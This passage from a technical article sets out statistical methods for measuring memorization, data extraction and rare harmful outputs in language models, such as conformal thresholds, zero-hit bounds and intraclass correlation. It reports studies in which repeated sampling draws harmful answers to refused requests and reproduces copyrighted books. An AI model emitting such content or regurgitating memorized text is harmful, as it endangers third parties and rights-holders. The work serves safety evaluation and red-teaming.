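Suppose there are 5,000 controls and the target is 0.1%. If four controls score at least as high as the passage, p is 5/5,001, or 0.09998%, and the passage passes. If five do, p is 6/5,001, or about 0.12%, and it fails. The passage must therefore score strictly higher than the fifth-highest control. For N controls and a target of α, the threshold is the Kth-highest control score, where K is α × (N + 1) rounded down. Here, 0.001 × 5,001 is 5.001, so K is 5.

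If the tested passage was not in the training data and is otherwise like the controls, its score is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of placing in the top five is therefore 5/5,001, whatever the distribution of scores.

The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 5,000 controls, p cannot be lower than 1/5,001, or about 0.02%. A tester who wants a false-positive rate of one in a million needs 999,999 controls.

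Prompts that ask the model to repeat a text need no special rule, because they also raise the controls' scores, and therefore the threshold. The same correction applies to more powerful extraction methods. *Are Samples Extracted From Large Language Models Memorized?* reports that some methods that require a lot of compute extract less than simpler ones at the same false-positive rate.

### What the guarantee covers

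The guarantee is an average over the sets of controls a tester might draw, so any particular set can give a threshold that is too low or too high. With 5,000 controls and the fifth-highest score as the threshold, the true false-positive rate is between 0.032% and 0.205% for 95% of sets, and it exceeds 0.1% for about 44% of them. A tester can be 95% confident only that their own threshold's false-positive rate is at most 0.18%.

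The guarantee also applies to each passage separately. Testing 5,000 passages that the model never saw would produce about five false flags on average. The chance of at least one is about 97%, because there are none only if controls take all of the top five places in a ranking of 10,000.

The Bonferroni correction, the standard way to limit the chance of any false flag, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Keeping that chance to 0.1% across 5,000 passages would take about five million controls. The less demanding Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of flagged passages that are false positives.

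A passage that fails the test may still be memorized, since another prompt might draw it out. Morris and colleagues found that some of their models reproduced no training passages, yet a test of how well the models predicted each passage could still accurately identify which ones were in the training data.

The test's accuracy depends on how well the controls match the tested passages. If some controls contain text from the training data, the threshold will probably be too high and the test will miss memorized passages. If the controls are harder to predict than the tested passages, the threshold will be too low and the real false-positive rate will be higher than the stated one. Using newer text as controls could cause this second problem. The training data may include the facts in a 2022 article from many other sources, which makes the article easier to predict than one about events in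 2024, even if the model memorized neither article's wording.

Sometimes no closely matched control text exists. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a tester would have to use recent mysteries by other writers as controls. Cooper and colleagues accept these looser comparisons if the tester describes the controls and qualifies the claim.

### Wikipedia passages

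To estimate a memorization rate, Cooper and colleagues drew 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated from January 2021 to December 2023, the month OLMo 2's training data ends. They drew 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024. They gave the base version of OLMo 2 32B a 50-token prefix from each passage and tested suffixes of 10 and 50 tokens.

| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
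| Training suffixes reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor for greedy decoding | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate with top-k sampling | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Calibrated memorization rate at that threshold | 1.06% | 2.64% |

Greedy decoding either reproduces a suffix or doesn't, so the tester cannot adjust the threshold. The false-positive floor is the rate at which the test would flag unseen text. The tester calculates it by adding one to the number of controls the model reproduced and dividing by 5,001. For 10-token suffixes, the floor is about 24% of the rate for training text, so predictable text could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions, though the comparison doesn't show which ones.

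The 0.04% floor for 50-token suffixes comes from a single control. That control turned out to contain text from before the cut-off, so the true floor is probably lower.

With top-k sampling, each suffix has a generation probability, so the tester can choose a threshold τ. The calibrated memorization rate is:

M(τ) = G(τ) − F(τ)

G(τ) is the share of training passages that score above the threshold, and F(τ), the false-positive rate, is the share of unseen passages that do. For 50-token suffixes, G(τ) was 2.74% and F(τ) was 0.1%, a difference of 2.64%. If the unseen passages closely resemble the training passages, this difference is a lower bound on the share of passages the model has memorized, because some memorized passages score below the threshold.

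Calibration reverses which suffix length shows more memorization. The greedy rate is about ten times as high for short suffixes as for long ones, but the calibrated rate for short suffixes is less than half the rate for long ones. Short suffixes are so often predictable that the model has to be almost certain of one before it counts as evidence of memorization. A much lower probability is enough for a 50-token suffix, because unseen suffixes of that length rarely have a probability of even one in 100,000.

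A few bad controls can greatly lower the calibrated rate. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of the 5,000 controls contained older text. At the strictest threshold, set by the highest-scoring control, removing these 12 raised the calibrated rate for 50-token suffixes from 0.44% to 3.06%. A tester who uses a very strict threshold should therefore read the top-scoring controls.

Calibration also helps when comparing models of different sizes, because larger models are better at predicting unseen text too. Cooper and colleagues used plain sampling at T = 1 to test the OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. With a false-positive target of 1%, they measured calibrated rates of 7.62%, 9.08% and 11.38%, respectively. At a target of 0.1%, the two larger models were indistinguishable at about 3.7%.

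### Five-word matches

The length of a match has become an issue in copyright disputes. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper by another group, reports that commercial models can reproduce up to 85–90% of the words in some copyrighted books after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of texts). Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the method behind this figure is invalid. Cooper, who also led the work on the conformal test, published the critique after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about using *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* as evidence.

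The researchers fine-tuned each model on some books and tested it on others. They split each test book into excerpts of a few hundred words and had GPT-4o summarise each excerpt at about half its length. They then asked the fine-tuned model 100 times to write each excerpt from its summary. Every run of five or more words that matched any part of the book counted towards the total. A book with 300 excerpts would produce 30,000 answers, or about 100 times as much text as the book.

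With that much text, ordinary phrases such as "two cups on the table" have many chances to match. The summaries also contain the characters, events and some of the wording. The researchers removed five-word runs that appeared in the prompt, but a model could still rebuild a phrase from words scattered through the summary. Most extraction studies require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words by Cooper's estimate.

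Cooper accepts that the paper's longest copied passages, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine. The critique also doesn't establish how much of the 85–90% is false, because neither side measured a baseline by running the method on books the models had never seen.

### Whole books

The conformal test does not apply directly to a single book, because the book is not a random sample from a population and its overlapping windows share most of their text. For books, Cooper and colleagues scored every window of a newer, unseen book by the same author. They set the threshold at the highest probability the model gave to any of those windows, rounded up to the next power of ten. This threshold has no guaranteed false-positive rate.

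The test used Llama 3.1 70B and four books from its training data, with 50-token prefixes and suffixes. The percentages are extraction coverage, which counts a character if any suffix containing it passes.

| Book in the training data | Newer book used as control | Threshold | Coverage above the threshold | Coverage at 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
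| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none | Almost none |

Even a probability of 10⁻²¹ for 50 tokens corresponds to a geometric mean of 38% per token, which is high for new prose. The 0.1% minimum in the earlier study of 200 books was therefore much stricter than a test for memorization needs to be.

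A new book can quote old text, and one famous quotation could raise the threshold to nearly 1. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and also quotes *The Hunger Games*. Cooper and colleagues used the AI model Claude to search the web for the sources of high-scoring control passages. They removed a passage only after a person confirmed that it came from an older source.

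The analysis did not remove quotations from the books under test, so some of the coverage could come from text that the model memorized elsewhere. The control's length also matters because a short book has fewer chances to produce a high score. But most of the coverage remains even at 100,000 times the threshold, so small errors in the threshold would not change the result. *Killer Instinct* was in the training data and is much older than its control, but only one of its windows passed, so the method doesn't make every older book look memorized.

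### Memorized but out of reach

A passage can pass the memorization test and still have almost no chance of appearing in an answer. If a model has a 10⁻²¹ probability of generating the passage on each try, it needs about 3 × 10²¹ tries to have a 95% chance of generating it at least once. At 1,000 tries a second, this would take almost seven times the age of the universe.

Cooper and colleagues therefore proposed a new definition of extractable memorization in 2026. The tester first fixes the extraction procedure, a query budget n and a small allowed chance of failure δ. A passage is extractably memorized if it meets two conditions:

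- **Memorization:** its score is above a threshold set with matched controls.
- **Realistic extraction:** the procedure generates it within n queries with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

For *The Da Vinci Code*, n was 100,000 and δ was 5%, which requires a generation probability of at least about one in 33,000. Suffixes that passed the memorization test covered 68.5% of the book, and exact suffixes that also met this probability requirement covered 12.3%. About 56% of the book is therefore memorized but too unlikely to be generated exactly at this budget. Allowing up to five token edits raised the share that could be generated from 12.3% to at least 18.7%.

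The budget is per passage, so extracting all of these passages would take many times 100,000 queries. The definition doesn't set a budget, so any reported rate of extractable memorization needs to come with both n and δ.

The second condition also allows methods other than sampling if they take a comparable amount of computation. Cooper and colleagues' beam search takes about as much computation as 20 samples, and its 800 continuations included the exact text for suffixes covering 10.4% of the book. That 10.4% includes 1.8% of the book that 100,000 samples would probably miss. However, someone without the book could not tell which of the 800 continuations was correct, and the top-ranked one was correct for only 6.1% of the book.

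The prompts here came from the training data, which the 2026 definition allows but the 2023 definition does not. The 12.3% figure therefore doesn't measure how much someone without a copy of the book could extract.

### Can models complete text they never saw?

Some researchers argue that extraction is weak evidence of memorization even for longer passages. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this by deleting text from the training data and training new models from scratch. Their main 1.6-billion-parameter model completed about 152,000 passages from its training data, producing the last 25 tokens of each when given the first 25. A model retrained without any exact copies of these passages still completed about 40% of them.

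Liu and colleagues then searched the original training data for a few randomly chosen surviving passages and found near-copies of all of them. When they instead deleted any stretch of text that shared at least five consecutive tokens with a passage, the share of passages that the new model completed fell to about 1%. Many of those it still completed were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no passage that the model had reproduced by composing it creatively.

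The type of text probably contributed to the 40% figure. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a replication with a different model, OLMo 2 1B, in which many of the passages the model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate. Such text tends to exist in slightly different versions, so deleting one exact wording leaves many near-copies.

Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit this. They fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 altered versions of a recent text, for instance with random tokens inserted at regular intervals. Some models could then complete the original word for word, although a search for long exact matches would not have found it in the fine-tuning data.

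Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-copy of a passage counts as training data, so completing the passage can still be evidence of memorization. This reply fits Liu and colleagues' results well. The two groups mainly disagree about what it means for a text to be in the training data. A completion can show that the model learned a passage's wording without showing that the developer used a particular file. For example, the model in a copyright case might have memorized a page of a novel from websites that quote it.

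The reply is less convincing against Morris and colleagues, who trained models on web text. The dataset's creators had already removed duplicates, and Morris and colleagues removed more that appeared when they shortened the passages to 64 tokens. With small training sets, the models could complete every training passage after a 32-token prefix. As the training sets grew, the completion rate fell until it nearly matched the rate for 10,000 unseen passages. Morris and colleagues concluded that all the remaining completions came from generalization, the ability to predict new text. Some near-copies could have remained in the data, but the paper doesn't show that they explain the result.

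This experiment includes its own comparison with unseen text and gives a calibrated memorization rate of about zero. That is good evidence about the average passage in a large, carefully deduplicated dataset, at least for the relatively small models trained in the experiment. It doesn't rule out memorization of popular books, which can appear many times in ordinary training data. OLMo 2's 2.64% on Wikipedia and Llama 3.1's results on three of the four books were well above the same models' results on unseen text.

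## Bounds from sampling when hits are few or absent

Forbidden content has no fixed text to score, so the tester has to sample answers from the model, run a detector on each one and count the hits. The arithmetic is easiest to follow if we assume the detector never makes mistakes, although real detectors do.

A tester who finds no hits learns more from an upper bound on the rate than from the obvious estimate, the number of hits divided by the number of answers. That estimate is then zero, however few answers the tester drew.

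### No hits

If each answer has an elicitation probability of p, then n independent answers contain no hits with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention rules out any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation, known as the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

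| Clean answers | Highest rate left at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 78% |
| 20 | 14% | 21% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.88% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.046% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 0.00015% |

After 10,000 clean answers, the rate could still be as high as 3 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 3,300. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean answers.

The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above the bound, the test would find no hits less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test, so it need not be 95%.

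Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often common safety benchmarks would miss a real problem. With one answer to each of the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, a model with a hit rate of 0.1% would produce no hits 73% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, but the largest of the eight benchmarks Kaur examined has only 2,100. For a hit rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough, and most of the benchmarks have at least that many.

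A tester needs far fewer samples to learn only what a model usually does. Larsen found that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of 20 answers 92.5% of the time, and recommended at least three samples per prompt. But a behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000 would be absent from all 20 answers 98% of the time, so the majority label does not reveal rare hits.

### A few hits

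The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the same reasoning to any number of hits. For k hits in n answers, a 95% interval has these ends:

- **Upper end:** the rate at which k or fewer hits would occur 2.5% of the time.
- **Lower end:** the rate at which k or more hits would occur 2.5% of the time.

For 10 hits in 10,000 answers, the interval runs from 0.00048 to 0.00184, so the true rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly twice the observed 0.001. Angell and colleagues give this interval in a footnote, but a misprint makes the upper end ten times too small.

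A tester who only needs an upper bound can put the whole 5% error probability at the upper end. The bound is then 3/n for zero hits (the rule of three), 4.7/n for one, 6.3/n for two, 7.8/n for three and 17/n for ten. Software usually returns the two-sided interval, whose upper limit for zero hits is 3.7/n because it allows only 2.5% at that end.

Many model evaluations instead use the normal approximation, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. For 10 hits in 10,000 it gives 0.00038 to 0.00162, which is too low at both ends. For three hits the lower end is negative. For zero hits the standard error is zero, so the interval is a single point at zero, even though finding no hits doesn't prove that the event never happens.

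Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem on simulated benchmarks. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The simulated accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the method does much worse for rare events. If the true rate is one in 10,000, 37% of tests with 10,000 answers contain no hits, and in those tests the interval always misses the true rate.

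Bowyer and colleagues consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide and recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which stays sensible for small counts. For 10 hits in 10,000 samples, the Wilson interval is 0.00054 to 0.00184, only slightly narrower than the Clopper–Pearson interval.

For very rare events, though, the extra width of the Clopper–Pearson interval can be worthwhile. Suppose the true rate is 1.7 in 100,000 and the tester draws 10,000 answers. About 16% of such tests contain at least one hit, and the Wilson interval then starts above the true rate. Its nominal error rate is 5%, but it is wrong 16% of the time, although these errors overstate the model's risk. Clopper–Pearson keeps the error rate at or below 5% for every true rate, so it is the more cautious default for safety claims.

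Comparing two models takes more data than bounding the rate of one. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts per model. With the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the chance is about 23%.

### How much the prior matters

A Bayesian interval gives the probability that the rate lies in a certain range, but the tester first has to choose a prior, a distribution describing which rates were plausible before the test. The usual choice is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), because it is easy to update. After k hits in n answers, it becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

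With a = b = 1, the prior is uniform, so every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. For 10 hits in 10,000, the central 95% of the updated distribution runs from 0.00055 to 0.00184. For zero hits, the upper bound is almost exactly the one given by the rule of three. Littlewood and Wright (1997) prove in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* that with a uniform prior, the test length needed for a given bound is always one trial shorter than in the classical calculation.

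This agreement can make the uniform prior look neutral, but it implies an average hit rate of 50% before any testing, which is absurd for a model trained to refuse. Other reasonable priors give quite different answers when there are no hits. These are the 95% upper bounds for 10,000 answers:

| Prior | No hits | 10 hits |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.00030 | 0.00170 |
| Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight near 0 and 1 | 0.00019 | 0.00163 |
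| Equal weight on every tenfold range from 10⁻⁹ to 1 | 0.00005 | 0.00157 |

The choice of prior changes the bound by about 8% when there are 10 hits, but sixfold when there are none. Extending the last prior down to 10⁻¹² would lower its zero-hit bound to 0.00003 without any new data. A report that gives a Bayesian bound from a test with no hits therefore needs to state the prior, and ideally also give the bounds from one or two other priors.

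Standard software can also give a misleading interval when a test finds no hits. The code that Bowyer and colleagues provide returns the central 95% of the posterior distribution, which leaves out 2.5% at each end. For a test of 10,000 answers with no hits, this interval runs from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. If the true rate is one in a million, 99% of such tests will find no hits, and the interval will exclude the true rate in all of them. A one-sided upper bound avoids this problem because its range starts at zero.

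Kaur measures the strength of a clean result by how much it should shift the odds between two possible rates. A run of 520 prompts with no hits lowers the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate by a factor of about 14. But it lowers the odds of 0.1% against 0.05% by only 23%, so someone who thought these two rates equally likely should still think them nearly equally likely.

### 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests

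Angell and colleagues compared greedy decoding with 10,000 samples per request, using the StrongREJECT requests without any jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's refusals). Their judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. All five models gave harmful answers to many more requests under repeated sampling than under greedy decoding.

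| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The greedy figures come from very few requests. For example, 1.6% is five of the 313, and 0.3% is one. The number of samples also affects which model looks safer. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per request.

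In the right-hand column, a request counts the same whether it drew one harmful answer or 5,000, so the column does not measure the rate of harmful answers. A single hit in 10,000 samples is compatible with any rate from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. The column's values would also keep rising with more samples, so they are comparable across studies only if the studies draw the same number.

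For each request without a hit, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴ on the rate. Olmo 3 7B had 257 such requests, which together produced 2.57 million clean answers. Those answers can't be combined to show that the average rate is about one in a million or less, because the requests were selected for having no hits. A combined bound is valid only for a group chosen before the test.

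If all 3.13 million answers from one model had been clean, the tester could have concluded that the model's average rate over these 313 requests was below one in a million. That conclusion would not extend to other harmful requests, even from the same source, because 313 requests are a small sample no matter how many times the model answers each one.

### Many answers to a few prompts

Answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. If a prompt often draws out forbidden content, sampling it again adds little information about other prompts.

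Survey statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ. For hits and misses, it is the variance of the elicitation probability between prompts, divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average over prompts. If every prompt has the same elicitation probability, ρ is 0. If each prompt produces either all hits or none, ρ is 1. With m answers per prompt, the variance of the estimated average is larger than for independent answers by a factor called the design effect:

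design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of answers divided by the design effect. With 100 prompts, 100 answers to each and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so the 10,000 answers carry about as much information as 480 independent ones.

More answers per prompt would hardly help, because the answers to one prompt never provide more information than 1/ρ independent answers. Here that limit is five per prompt, or 500 in total. A tester who wants the average over a population of prompts should therefore send as many different prompts as possible, even if the model answers each only once. Repeated sampling is the right choice for studying particular prompts. If the tester cares only about those 100 prompts, clustering does not reduce the effective sample size.

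#### Measured correlations

The correlation varies widely between tests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it for groups of related benchmark questions, where the same formula applies, and found about 0.74 for maths problems that differed only in details such as names and numbers, but about 0.037 for programming tasks from the same software project.

When Qiu drew 100 maths problems from 10 templates rather than from 100, the standard deviation of the score rose from 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points. The 95% intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score only 51% of the time. Widening them by the square root of the design effect, with ρ estimated from separate pilot data, raised coverage to between 93% and 98% for the clustered tests.

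The correction worked less well for the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. With 10 templates, the widened intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time. Safety tests that report the share of prompts with at least one hit may have the same problem, since that measure has the same form.

Repeated answers from one model can be even more alike. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports an experiment in which models rated the same items ten times. Correlations on the main benchmark ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

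#### Clean results from clustered samples

Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. The beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own rate drawn from a beta distribution, is more suitable. For 10,000 clean answers to 100 prompts, the upper bound depends heavily on ρ:

| Assumption about the prompts | 95% upper bound on the average rate |
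|---|---|
| All have the same rate (ρ = 0) | 0.03% |
| Beta-binomial with ρ = 0.2 | 0.22% |
| Each gives all hits or none (ρ = 1) | 3% |

A test with no hits can't show which row applies, because every prompt has the same observed rate of zero. The tester has to estimate ρ from an earlier test that did produce hits, or assume the worst case, ρ = 1, and use the number of prompts as the sample size instead of the number of answers.

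Reports often omit the numbers needed to compute these bounds. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which describes a test with 328 prompts and five answers to each. For four of the prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, so the 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. The card omits how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. If one harmful answer was enough to flag a prompt, the total could be from 4 to 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of answers.

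An attacker who adjusts each prompt after seeing the last answer creates stronger dependence. Kaur counts each such campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. Repeating the trial means starting again with a different person or random seed.

### Zero-failure tests

Reliability engineers use the zero-hit bound to plan tests of safety equipment. They choose the highest acceptable failure rate, p₀, and a confidence level, C, then calculate how many trials the system must pass without a single failure:

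n ≥ log(1 − C) / log(1 − p₀)

The same equation gives an extraction budget, where the rate is known and n is the number of tries needed for a likely success. Here the rate is unknown, and n is the number of clean trials needed to rule out p₀.

Cooper and colleagues set a limit of 100,000 queries for *The Da Vinci Code*. With that many queries, the model has a 95% chance of generating the target text at least once only if the probability per query is at least one in 33,000. Likewise, a tester who draws 100,000 answers and finds no hits can rule out rates above one in 33,000 at 95% confidence.

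A clean test therefore offers little reassurance about an attacker who can make as many queries as the tester did. If the true rate is just below the tester's bound, this attacker has almost a 95% chance of success. For that chance to be only 1%, the rate must be about 0.01 divided by the attacker's number of queries, and showing this takes 300 clean answers per attacker query. For an attacker with 1,000 queries, that is 300,000 clean answers to the attacker's own prompt.

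Littlewood and Wright describe a real zero-failure test for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The software was required to fail at most once per 1,000 demands. Showing this at 99% confidence takes 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure, and the operator planned 5,000. If one failure occurs, the required total rises to 6,636.

### When to stop

A zero-failure test can stop at the first hit without distorting the result, because one hit is enough to fail the system. But repeating the test until the system passes makes the result misleading. A system with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 has a 1% chance of passing the reactor test on a single attempt, and a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts.

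Extending the test after each failure also raises the chance of a wrong pass, though by less. Suppose a tester accepts an unchanged system if it has no failures in 4,603 trials, at most one in 6,636 or at most two in 8,403. A system with a failure rate of one in 1,000 would pass each rule alone about 1% of the time, but it would pass at least one of the three about 2% of the time.

Littlewood and Wright use a Bayesian calculation that takes earlier failures into account. In their example, if the reactor software fails on the 1,000th trial and engineers fix the fault, the new version has to pass another 5,635 trials. If the failure comes on the 4,602nd trial instead, 2,033 more are enough. They assume that a fix does not introduce new faults, which is risky for a language model because further training to remove one harmful answer can change the model's other answers too. After retraining,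 it is safer to restart the test and not count the earlier clean answers.

Stopping at the first hit biases the estimated rate upward. If a tester draws answers until the first hit and reports one divided by the number of answers, the average estimate is p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p), where p is the true rate. For a true rate of 0.001, that is 0.0069, nearly seven times too high, because a hit that comes early by chance produces a very large estimate. A tester can avoid this bias by deciding in advance to stop at the rth hit, where r is at least 2, and reporting (r − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the number of answers drawn. This estimate equals the true rate on average.

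Someone who wants to check the results repeatedly can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed to remain valid whenever the tester stops. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) develops these for benchmark accuracy. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to repeated answers to one prompt. After n answers, its interval extends this far on either side of the observed rate:

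√(log(2 log₂(2n) / δ) / 2n)

Here δ is the allowed chance of error. This formula is a poor choice for rare events because its width doesn't shrink when hits are rare. With δ = 5%, 10,000 clean answers give an upper bound of 1.8%, 60 times the bound from the rule of three. Getting the bound down to 0.1% takes about 3.4 million clean answers instead of 2,995.

A simpler solution for rare events is to plan a few checks in advance and divide the 5% error rate among them. With three checks, each gets 1.67%, which raises the zero-hit bound from 3/n to 4.1/n.

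### Why testing cannot show very low rates

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. Software at that limit would run for about ten billion hours between failures on average, so waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

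Fixing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which programmers repeatedly found and removed bugs. On that trend, one program would reach the required reliability only after 23 bugs had been removed, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses Bayesian statistics to show that a system that has run for some time without failing has a 50% chance of running at least as long again without failing, if the tester had no useful information beforehand. For a language model that has given n clean answers, a uniform prior on the failure rate gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m answers are also clean. After 10,000 clean answers, the next 10,000 have about a 50% chance of all being clean,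 and the next million have about a 1% chance.

Strong prior evidence could justify more confidence, but most of that confidence would then come from the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a tester wants to show that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. The tester essentially has to believe the system is that reliable before the test begins.

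#### Which assumptions hold for language models

Both papers assume a constant failure rate during the test. This assumption fits repeated answers to one prompt well, as long as the model and the decoding policy stay the same. It arguably fits them better than it fits ordinary software, which usually gives the same output each time it receives the same input in the same state.

Language models are also much faster to test than aircraft. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. For a system that receives one input a month and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, they calculate a test time of 16 days instead of a million years. Identical copies of a language model can also answer many prompts at once. The experiment by Angell and colleagues shows that collecting three million answers is feasible.

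Showing that a rate is below one in a billion takes three billion answers without a hit, roughly what ChatGPT gives in 29 hours at 2.5 billion a day. A large provider could collect that many after release but could hardly do so before. It would also need a detector that almost never makes a mistake. Butler and Finelli point out that checking whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it.

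Test inputs also have to represent real use, which is the hardest requirement to meet for language models. The reactor operator had a simulator that could generate realistic emergencies. Nobody has an equivalent for everything people might ask a chatbot, and attackers deliberately look for prompts the tester missed. Kaur compared the wording of two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Those queries were mostly ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent attacks. A clean result on one set of prompts doesn't bound the rate for another without some further assumption.

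Both papers also treat the system mainly as a black box. A tester with access to the model's weights can use other methods, such as importance sampling, which can estimate some rare probabilities with far fewer answers.

#### Stress tests and backup systems

Engineers often shorten a test by making conditions harsher than in normal use. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, applies this idea to language models by sampling the same prompts many times at several temperatures. In the first experiment, with 100 samples per prompt, the failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1.

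Broadwater's second experiment used 100 samples per prompt at temperature 0 but 20 at temperature 0.8, on the grounds that failures appear sooner when answers are more random. If all 20 answers are clean, the prompt's failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that stress tests help find faults in software but are a poor way to measure its reliability. An engineer who knows how a beam responds to weight can overload it and infer how it will behave under a normal load, but software has no comparable measure of stress. A language model's sampling temperature doesn't provide one, because raising it can make a harmful answer more or less likely. A test that finds no harmful answers at temperature 1 therefore doesn't prove that the rate is low at temperature 0.2.

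Their alternative is to design the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on an extremely low failure rate. British guidelines for nuclear plants at the time let no one assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety systems. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be an output filter or a human check.

The failure rates of a model and its output filter can be multiplied only if the two fail independently. If a model emits forbidden content once in 10,000 answers and a filter misses 1% of harmful text in tests, multiplying the rates predicts that one answer in a million gets through. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than this method predicts, partly because some inputs are difficult for every program. Similarly, a request disguised well enough to get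 past the model's training may also produce an answer that the filter misses.

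## Correcting for errors in detecting hits

Real detectors miss some hits and flag some harmless answers. A detector's sensitivity, r, is the share of hits it flags. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless answers it flags. When hits are rare, almost every answer is harmless, so even a small false-positive rate can produce far more false flags than correct ones.

Suppose the true rate is one in 100,000, the sensitivity is 90% and the false-positive rate is 0.1%. These are the expected counts for a million answers:

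| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless answers | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |
| Total | 1,009 | 998,991 | 1,000,000 |

The observed rate is about 0.1%, roughly 100 times the true rate, and only 0.9% of the flags mark real hits. A model that never produced a hit would get 1,000 flags instead of 1,009.

Pinterest has this problem when it estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, calculate that at a true rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags false. They therefore write the instructions for their judging model mainly to reduce false positives, while still catching enough violations.

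### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists use a standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let θ be the true rate and q the observed rate. Flags come from the hits that the detector catches and the harmless answers that it wrongly flags:

q = rθ + f(1 − θ)
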